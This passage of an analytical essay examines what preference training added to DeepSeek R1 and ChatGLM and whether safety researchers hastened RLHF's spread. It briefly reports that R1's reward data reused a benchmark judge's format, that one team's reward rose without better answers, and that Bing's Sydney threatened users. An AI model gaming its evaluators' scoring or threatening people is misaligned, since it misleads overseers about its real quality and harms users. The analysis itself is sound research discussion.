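In the second stage, DeepSeek trained with checkable rewards and a small reward for consistent language, and AlpacaEval rose by only 5.7 points while ArenaHard fell by 3.8. Most of the later jump therefore probably came from the last 400 steps, unless such training had a very different effect the second time. DeepSeek also found that training too long on preference rewards lowered Codeforces performance, which suggests that these rewards did not cause the gain on Codeforces.

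ArenaHard also had an unusual connection to R1's training. To produce data for the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had V3 compare pairs of answers, using the prompt format that ArenaHard gives its judge. R1 was therefore trained to satisfy nearly the same instructions that the test's judge would follow, although that judge was GPT-4 rather than V3. This may have raised R1's ArenaHard score without making its answers any more helpful.

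This overlap doesn't seem to account for the whole gain. The final stage cut the distance to a perfect score by about two thirds on both ArenaHard (from 24.4 points to 7.7) and AlpacaEval (from 37.9 to 12.4), although DeepSeek did not use AlpacaEval's format for training. If familiarity with the marking scheme were the main cause, ArenaHard should have improved more. AlpacaEval's score is also adjusted for length, so longer answers are an unlikely explanation. But language models judged both tests and also supplied the training judgements. If such judges share preferences that people do not, both scores could exaggerate the improvement a human reader would notice.

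### Which abilities moved

The evidence that preference training improved knowledge and reasoning is weak. Human evaluators saw almost no change in ChatGLM's mathematics, and R1's scores on MMLU, GPQA and AIME barely moved during the stage that included preference rewards. The main evidence of a benefit is the improvement in GPT-4's scores for Zhipu's smaller model, but this may reflect clearer explanations, since GPT-4 graded the written answer as well as the result. On factual questions, R1 gained 5.2 points on SimpleQA in the last stage but lost 3.2 on the Chinese version.

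Preference training may have helped the models follow instructions a little better, but most of the improvement came from SFT. R1 scored 71.7 on IF-Eval after its first few thousand SFT examples. The large second round of SFT added 6.1 points. The final stage, which combined preference training with checkable rewards, added 5.2, some of which may be due to the checkable rewards. Preference training can also weaken this ability. After RLHF, ChatGLM sometimes produced invalid JSON when asked for JSON.

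The clear gains from preference training are in how much people, or models standing in for them, like the answers. Zhipu's evaluators looked for much the same qualities as the annotators whose choices trained the reward model, so the test partly measures whether the training reached its own target. Training can still miss that target, as the Fudan team found when its reward went up but its answers got no better. A company that competes for users also has good reason to care about this target, even if reaching it doesn't raise exam scores.

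In 2023, Bai and colleagues wrote that the effectiveness of RLHF was still under debate, and that more evidence was needed on how it makes models more intelligent and what drawbacks it might have.

### Adding ability or drawing it out

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards raises reasoning scores, but researchers disagree about why. Training may teach the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may make the model more reliable on problems the base model could already sometimes solve.

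One way to tell these apart is to give the model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p each time, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts looks incapable if it gets only one, but it has an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 80%, the model is far better for the user, though its chance of success in 100 attempts rises only to nearly 100%. In that case, training has mostly drawn out an ability the base model already had. Training has added a new ability if the trained model can solve a problem that the base model never solves, however many attempts it gets.

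DeepSeek's early work on mathematics suggested that reinforcement learning drew out abilities the model already had, because GRPO did not increase the share of questions that the model could solve in at least one of many attempts. *DeepSeek-R1*, published in 2025, introduces reinforcement learning as a way to encourage "the emergence of novel reasoning capabilities", but concludes that base models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning". It argues that drawing out this potential takes hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computing power, rather than large amounts of human annotation.

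R1-Zero's best-known result fits either interpretation. Its average score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. If the base model had a 15.6% chance on every problem, it would have solved about 93% of them at least once in 16 attempts, and training only made it more reliable. But if it always solved the same five problems and never solved the other 25, its average would have been almost the same, and training must have enabled it to solve many new problems. The truth is probably between these extremes, but an average over single attempts can't show where.

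GRPO's design gives some reason to expect that it draws out abilities the base model already has. It learns from differences between the model's own answers, so the model learns nothing from a problem it fails on every attempt. But this limit is weaker than it appears, because training on easier problems can bring harder ones within reach. Suppose a problem takes four steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts, so a group of 16 answers will almost never include a success. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 80%, the model will solve the whole problem 41% of the time. For practical purposes this is a new ability, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time.

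The same question applies to preference training, where the evidence is more indirect. Zhipu had dropped prompts whose answers all scored about the same, so PPO trained on prompts for which some of the SFT model's answers already scored noticeably higher than others. Much of the improvement may have consisted of giving those better answers more often. Hou and colleagues describe a simpler way to do this, fine-tuning the model on the highest-scoring of several answers. They expected PPO to do better because it keeps learning from new answers, but they did not report a comparison.

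## Would the recipe have appeared without safety researchers?

Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT came out. Some people in the safety community thought that research on RLHF had done more harm than good, because it made AI systems more useful and profitable and so sped up the development of dangerous ones. Christiano disagreed, partly because he thought other people would have developed the method anyway.

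### Christiano's case and Habryka's reply

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought imitation worked nearly as well and cruder techniques could fix many obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but it would also become increasingly certain that someone else would have done it. He added that safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so they probably account for a small part of its progress.

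In a much later footnote, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and that it might have brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three and a half years is about four days, but he called both wild guesses.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, replied in the comments that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He wrote that in the year and a half between the two, no capabilities-focused lab had built its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which shared many of its people with the original OpenAI group. The gap was actually nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion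 of investment would have, and he attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

Habryka also thought that defenders of RLHF research were being inconsistent. In earlier conversations they had told him that the work might not happen without them, but now Christiano was saying that it would have. Christiano answered that he had always expected companies to do RLHF eventually, and had wanted to do it before it was commercially important so that researchers could start on harder problems. This position is consistent, but it assumes that doing the work early did not also speed up its commercial use.

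Habryka's claim about GPT-3 was too strong. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024 that his team had built it on GPT-3.5, a newer model that was already good at language and code. Christiano thought three other things mattered more than RLHF: OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users, it was easy to try, and the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3.

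### Two models on the same base

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 allow a fairer comparison than GPT-3 and ChatGPT do. Both came from the GPT-3.5 series, but OpenAI trained the first with supervised learning and the second with PPO. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference.

Another person in the thread, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for about a year, saw a large improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a much less clear one after that. Someone else was unimpressed by text-davinci-002 in small Turing tests, but to them ChatGPT seemed better at dialogue from the day it came out.

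Later tests mostly support Christiano about ability. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), Ye, Chen and colleagues at Fudan University tested six OpenAI models on 21 datasets for language understanding. They concluded that RLHF made the models' responses more human-like but made the models worse at some tasks.

But a company deciding whether to release a chatbot also worries about its worst answers. One commenter pointed out that standard tests reveal little about how a model behaves when thousands of people are trying to make it misbehave. Another guessed that RLHF does less to improve good answers than to prevent bad ones. If so, text-davinci-002 could have been nearly as capable as its successor and still much riskier to release.

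Text-davinci-002 had also learned from human judgements, because its training data included outputs that people had rated highly. Comparing it with text-davinci-003 therefore tests what PPO and a reward model add, but cannot show how good a chatbot would have been without any human judgements. A product team could easily have thought of having people rate answers and then training on the best ones. In this case, though, the idea came from a company that already had RLHF, and commenters could not tell whether some of the rated outputs had come from RLHF models.

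### Bing's Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. It sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some users, and told a journalist that it loved him. Habryka took this as new evidence. The writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney on chat transcripts without RLHF. Habryka argued that if Gwern was right, Sydney was what the next best method produced, and it was not a viable product.

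Another commenter agreed with Gwern's guess but took Sydney's frequent repetition as a sign that Microsoft had done its supervised training badly. Text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA had not gone through RLHF, yet neither repeated itself a great deal. Habryka was sceptical and offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with supervised training alone, its failures would still be much worse than ChatGPT's.

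Microsoft first responded by limiting conversations to five turns, which did not show how the model had been trained. In March it confirmed that the new Bing ran on GPT-4, so Sydney and ChatGPT had different base models. Schulman told Patel that OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 still sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs", even though they used everything the company had developed for its instruction-following models, including reinforcement learning. Strange behaviour from an early GPT-4 model is therefore weak evidence that its developer had skipped RLHF.

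### Would Schulman have done it anyway?

Christiano gave Schulman as his main example of someone who would have built ChatGPT without him. In a University of California interview, Manke describes Schulman as the leader of the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. Schulman had also created PPO. Christiano said Schulman turned to language models because of GPT-3's success and would have done so whether or not RLHF existed. Schulman later gave Patel a similar account, saying that GPT-2 had not entirely convinced him and that he changed his and his team's work only after GPT-3.

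Habryka rejected the example because Schulman had safety motives too, and there is some evidence that he did. *What just happened?*, a recent essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, notes that Schulman co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that helped set the field's agenda. In 2021 Schulman was working on WebGPT, a system that answered questions using a web browser. The essay's author remembers him presenting it as alignment work, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several alignment researchers joined the project. In August 2024 Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment.

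ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT. According to Schulman, the next version clearly had to be conversational, because people usually want to ask follow-up questions and the model sometimes needs to ask what they meant. A developer with no interest in safety could have had the same practical reason. Chat also made labelling easier. Annotators had found it hard to say what it meant to complete a text helpfully, but they had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave.

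Patel asked whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought that a developer with access to GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close without reinforcement learning, but not with a single round of training on human-written answers. Even excellent human answers are hard for a model to fit, because the model may not be capable of producing them. The developer would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers and the model trained on the results. Schulman's answer is good evidence for Christiano's claim that supervised training could have produced something similar, although Schulman said the process would have taken real work and looked "a bit more like RL".

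In a later interview, quoted in TeamDay's summary *John Schulman*, Schulman also said that with full hindsight, a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. Full hindsight includes knowing which methods work. If that knowledge was what was missing, publishing the recipe gave other labs something valuable, even if others might eventually have rediscovered it.

### Ten billion dollars and a few weeks

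Habryka supported his $10 billion estimate with a rough calculation. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, that it could vary by about half from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on which products took off. Product success would then account for $50–125 billion. His $10 billion would be 8–20% of that, which seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product so far.

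Christiano had found the figure absurd, but he accepted it once he saw that Habryka defined investment so broadly that it amounted to an increase of only 2–5%. Christiano estimated that artificial general intelligence would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly into building such systems.

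The two disagreed more about how much of this was due to RLHF. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which by his figures would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought that a chatbot trained only on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

Investment has since grown far beyond the ten billion dollars they were discussing. *What just happened?* cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. But GPT-4, better chips and later reasoning models also contributed to the boom that followed ChatGPT, so the total doesn't show how much of it was due to RLHF.

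The essay agrees with Habryka but overstates the evidence. It treats Sydney's lack of RLHF as a fact. It also says that the large GPT-3 that did worse than the smallest InstructGPT had been through supervised fine-tuning. That GPT-3 had no fine-tuning, so the result does not show that RLHF improves on supervised training by as much as a hundredfold increase in size would.

### Learning from preferences before 2017

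The idea of training a machine on human judgements predates safety researchers' work on it. Knox and Stone's TAMER, from 2008, played Tetris by learning to predict a person's positive and negative signals and choosing moves likely to earn approval.

Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag in France replaced such signals with rankings. In *APRIL* (2012), the program demonstrates a new behaviour, a person says whether it is better than the best one so far, and the program updates its estimate of what the person wants. They had robot swarms in mind, for which an expert can hardly write a reward or demonstrate the right behaviour. A few dozen rankings were enough for the program to learn two small simulated tasks, driving an underpowered car out of a valley and choosing doses for a cancer patient. Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami in Japan applied preference learning to dialogue systems the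 same year. By 2013, there was enough work on preference learning for Christian Wirth and Johannes Fürnkranz at the Technical University of Darmstadt to write a survey of it.

Christiano and his co-authors acknowledged in 2017 that their method followed the same basic approach as that of Akrour's group. The earlier system relied on hand-designed features, while theirs used neural networks to learn from raw observations. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons but needed less than ten times as much human time, because each comparison involved short clips instead of whole performances.

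Someone would probably have combined preference learning with neural networks before long. In September 2019, the same month as OpenAI's first paper on applying this approach to language, Böhm, Gao and colleagues, also at Darmstadt, published *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. They wanted to improve summaries rather than make AI safer. They fitted a reward model to human ratings of 2,500 summaries and used it to train a summariser with reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its summaries above those of the best supervised systems.

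The Darmstadt paper shows that researchers with ordinary motives found the approach worth trying on text, but it came out two years after the 2017 experiments, so it can't show what would have happened without them. It's less clear that any of these researchers would have turned the approach into a general assistant. OpenAI's group kept at it for five years, through one failed prototype, because they believed the problem would matter a great deal later. An academic group working on summaries had neither that reason to persist nor a model like GPT-3.

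### LaMDA, Sparrow and the Chinese chatbots

Google is the best example of what a large company did on its own. It announced its chatbot LaMDA in May 2021 and described it in a paper in January 2022. Crowd workers labelled whether replies were sensible, specific, interesting and safe, and Google trained LaMDA to predict these labels. Google then used the predictions to select 800,000 good turns of dialogue from 2.5 million for fine-tuning. In conversation, LaMDA wrote several replies, discarded those it predicted were unsafe, and gave the one with the highest predicted quality.

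LaMDA thus had something close to a reward model, but Google did not train the chatbot against it with reinforcement learning. Google achieved much the same result by a different method, which supports Christiano's view that companies would have found ways to use human judgements. But LaMDA lacked a practical purpose. Schulman told Patel that Google's chatbots seemed suited to fun, such as pretending to be a character, and could not have helped him rework his code. Google also kept LaMDA to limited trials until 2023, when it launched Bard.

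DeepMind's Sparrow doesn't show that a rival would have reached RLHF without safety researchers, because it was itself alignment research. In September 2022 DeepMind described how it had trained this 70-billion-parameter chatbot with reinforcement learning and two reward models, one for what people preferred and one for whether a reply broke any of 23 rules. One of the paper's senior authors was Irving, who had come from OpenAI's RLHF team. Without safety researchers there would have been no Sparrow, and no Anthropic assistant either. *What just happened?* similarly argues that many of the people who might have built ChatGPT first were themselves alignment researchers, who justified their work by saying that somebody else would do it.

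GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2 had all been trained with RLHF by mid-2023, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, a survey of more than 250 papers. Habryka had said that RLHF teams with no link to Christiano would be better evidence than Schulman. Google and Meta were now using the method, but by then they could read OpenAI's papers and had seen ChatGPT succeed. Their choice shows that ordinary companies wanted RLHF once it existed, but adopting it was easier than inventing it.

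China had popular chatbots long before ChatGPT. Microsoft's team there launched XiaoIce as a companion in 2014, and its developers measured success largely by how many turns a conversation lasted. Later systems were closer to modern language models. Baidu's PLATO-XL, from 2021, had 11 billion parameters, and EVA, which Tsinghua researchers helped build the same year, had 2.8 billion. Both learned mainly from exchanges on social media.

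A model trained this way learns how strangers reply to each other online, and the training does little to teach it to summarise a contract or fix a program. None of the Chinese systems was on course to become an assistant just by getting bigger. But the separate parts existed. By August 2022, Zhipu and Tsinghua had their base model GLM-130B, and Baidu had years of experience with dialogue.

### Taking away one thing at a time

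One way to gauge how much Chinese developers depended on safety research is to take one event at a time and imagine that it never happened but everything else went on as before. The delays below are rough estimates.

| What never happens | What Chinese labs would still have had | Delay to their chat assistants |
|---|---|---|
| The 2017 paper | Earlier preference research, instruction tuning and probably a Western chatbot to imitate | Little for a basic assistant, up to two years for one with RLHF |
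| InstructGPT's publication | Other papers by OpenAI and Anthropic, public comparison data and ChatGPT | Weeks or a few months |
| ChatGPT's release | The whole published recipe | About four months if GPT-4 had filled its place, perhaps a year or more if nothing had |

Without the 2017 paper, a product team at OpenAI or Google would still have wanted GPT-3 to follow instructions. The obvious first step was to train it on example answers, but RLHF would have taken longer. Irving's team needed about two years, from 2018 to 2020, to develop a method that seemed ready for production, and InstructGPT followed about 18 months later. At the same pace, a team that started from nothing when GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020 would have finished around the end of 2023, almost two years after InstructGPT. That delay is probably an upper limit, because the original team spent part of its time building software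 and waiting for better models.

RLHF research was itself one of the reasons OpenAI scaled up its language models, which complicates the answer. *What just happened?* quotes Amodei telling the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Irving recalled that when models would not follow instructions, the answer was to make them stronger. Christiano, who according to the essay opposed this strategy inside OpenAI, wrote in his exchange with Habryka that the big argument for a harmful effect was the involvement of safety-minded people in training language models, not RLHF. Others at OpenAI had their own reasons for scaling, so GPT-3 would probably have come eventually. But a delay to GPT-3 would have set Chinese labs back more than a delay to reward models. Huawei's PanGu-α, an early Chinese model of comparable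 size, appeared in April 2021, less than a year after GPT-3.

Withholding the InstructGPT paper would have mattered much less. OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries already contained all three steps, Anthropic published its own version a month after InstructGPT, and the ChatGPT announcement outlined the method. Without the InstructGPT paper, Chinese developers would have lacked the evidence that the recipe worked on ordinary customers' requests, and some settings that they ended up changing anyway. The effect would have been more serious if both OpenAI and Anthropic had kept their work secret. A lab that knew only the name of the method would have had to repeat much of the work that Fudan's researchers found hard even with access to the papers.

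The third case compares what Chinese developers did after the method was published with what they did after ChatGPT showed that people wanted the product. OpenAI published the InstructGPT paper in March 2022, and in the almost nine months before ChatGPT, neither Zhipu nor Alibaba released an assistant trained that way. Baichuan and DeepSeek did not yet exist. Three and a half months after ChatGPT's release, in the same week of March 2023, Zhipu released ChatGLM-6B and Baidu presented its chatbot, ERNIE Bot. Both companies said they had used supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

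This comparison suggests that ChatGPT, rather than the paper, was the trigger, but it is not conclusive. Nine months is a short time to copy a difficult method, and Zhipu's large base model was ready only in August 2022. Both companies must also have been able to draw on earlier work, because nobody builds an assistant from nothing in three and a half months. They would have moved more slowly without ChatGPT.

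ChatGPT made the clearest difference in funding. In *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao reports that a Chinese AI researcher told her in early 2023 that what OpenAI did could have happened only in Silicon Valley. The researcher said that no Chinese team, however talented, would have received a billion dollars for an expensive technology without a clear account of its use. Once ChatGPT had demonstrated a use, Chinese investors readily funded large models. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said that people often described China as a year or two behind in AI, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation. Neither was discussing alignment research, but both described an industry that waited for someone else to show what was worth building.

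The length of the wait would have depended on who else was ready. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Christiano thought that GPT-4's release would have shown people what these models could do if ChatGPT had not. Anthropic had trained its first Claude by the spring of 2022 but chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, and Google was holding LaMDA back. If OpenAI had been equally cautious with GPT-4, the proof might have taken a year or more to arrive.

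ChatGPT's release was a product decision, so its influence on China should not simply count as an effect of safety research. But RLHF may have helped the product stay available. The blog Astral Codex Ten described a cycle in which a company launches a chatbot, journalists trick it into saying something offensive, and the company recalls it or promises to do better. RLHF was OpenAI's main defence against this. Microsoft's Sydney chatbot is a partial counterexample, since Microsoft restricted it but kept it online. By then, however, ChatGPT had shown how much demand there was, and a company may tolerate more embarrassment when it knows there is a market.

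### Was the method worth its cost?

*What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. It says OpenAI's papers on RLHF for language models are close to what a far-sighted company interested only in capabilities would have produced. Its author is less sure that the acceleration was bad for the world, and objects mainly to how researchers justified it.

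One of those justifications was an overhang. Christiano argued that if people held back an easy improvement, the world would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up suddenly. Avoiding RLHF would therefore slow progress now but make it faster and more abrupt later. He would rather see the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because the cheaper they are, the more room there is for spending to jump.

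The essay replies that people can use this argument to defend speeding up anything. Researchers have applied it to algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that some other bottleneck would limit the long-run effect. If safety researchers find a reason to relieve every bottleneck, nothing is left to slow progress. The objection is good because progress normally builds on earlier progress. It does not refute Christiano's narrower claim about RLHF, but it means that claim needs evidence about what the limiting factor was, and his essay gives little.

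Christiano saw two benefits of RLHF that do not depend on overhangs. He thought a working version let researchers study how models mislead the people judging them, which they could previously only speculate about. He also thought RLHF was a cleaner and more flexible way to steer a model than the improvised fixes companies would otherwise have used, because developers can change what it rewards.

In the exchange with Habryka, he conceded that he had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with models of modest size, and had been wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Most of the follow-up work did not go well even with GPT-3. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for companies to develop RLHF and meanwhile pursued approaches that worked with smaller models. He called this the most convincing argument against the work's impact.

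Christiano replied to people who wished that nobody had published the method by saying it was unrealistic to rely on companies never thinking of it. His reply is stronger the easier RLHF was to discover. The easier it was, the less difference safety researchers made, for better or worse, by discovering it first.
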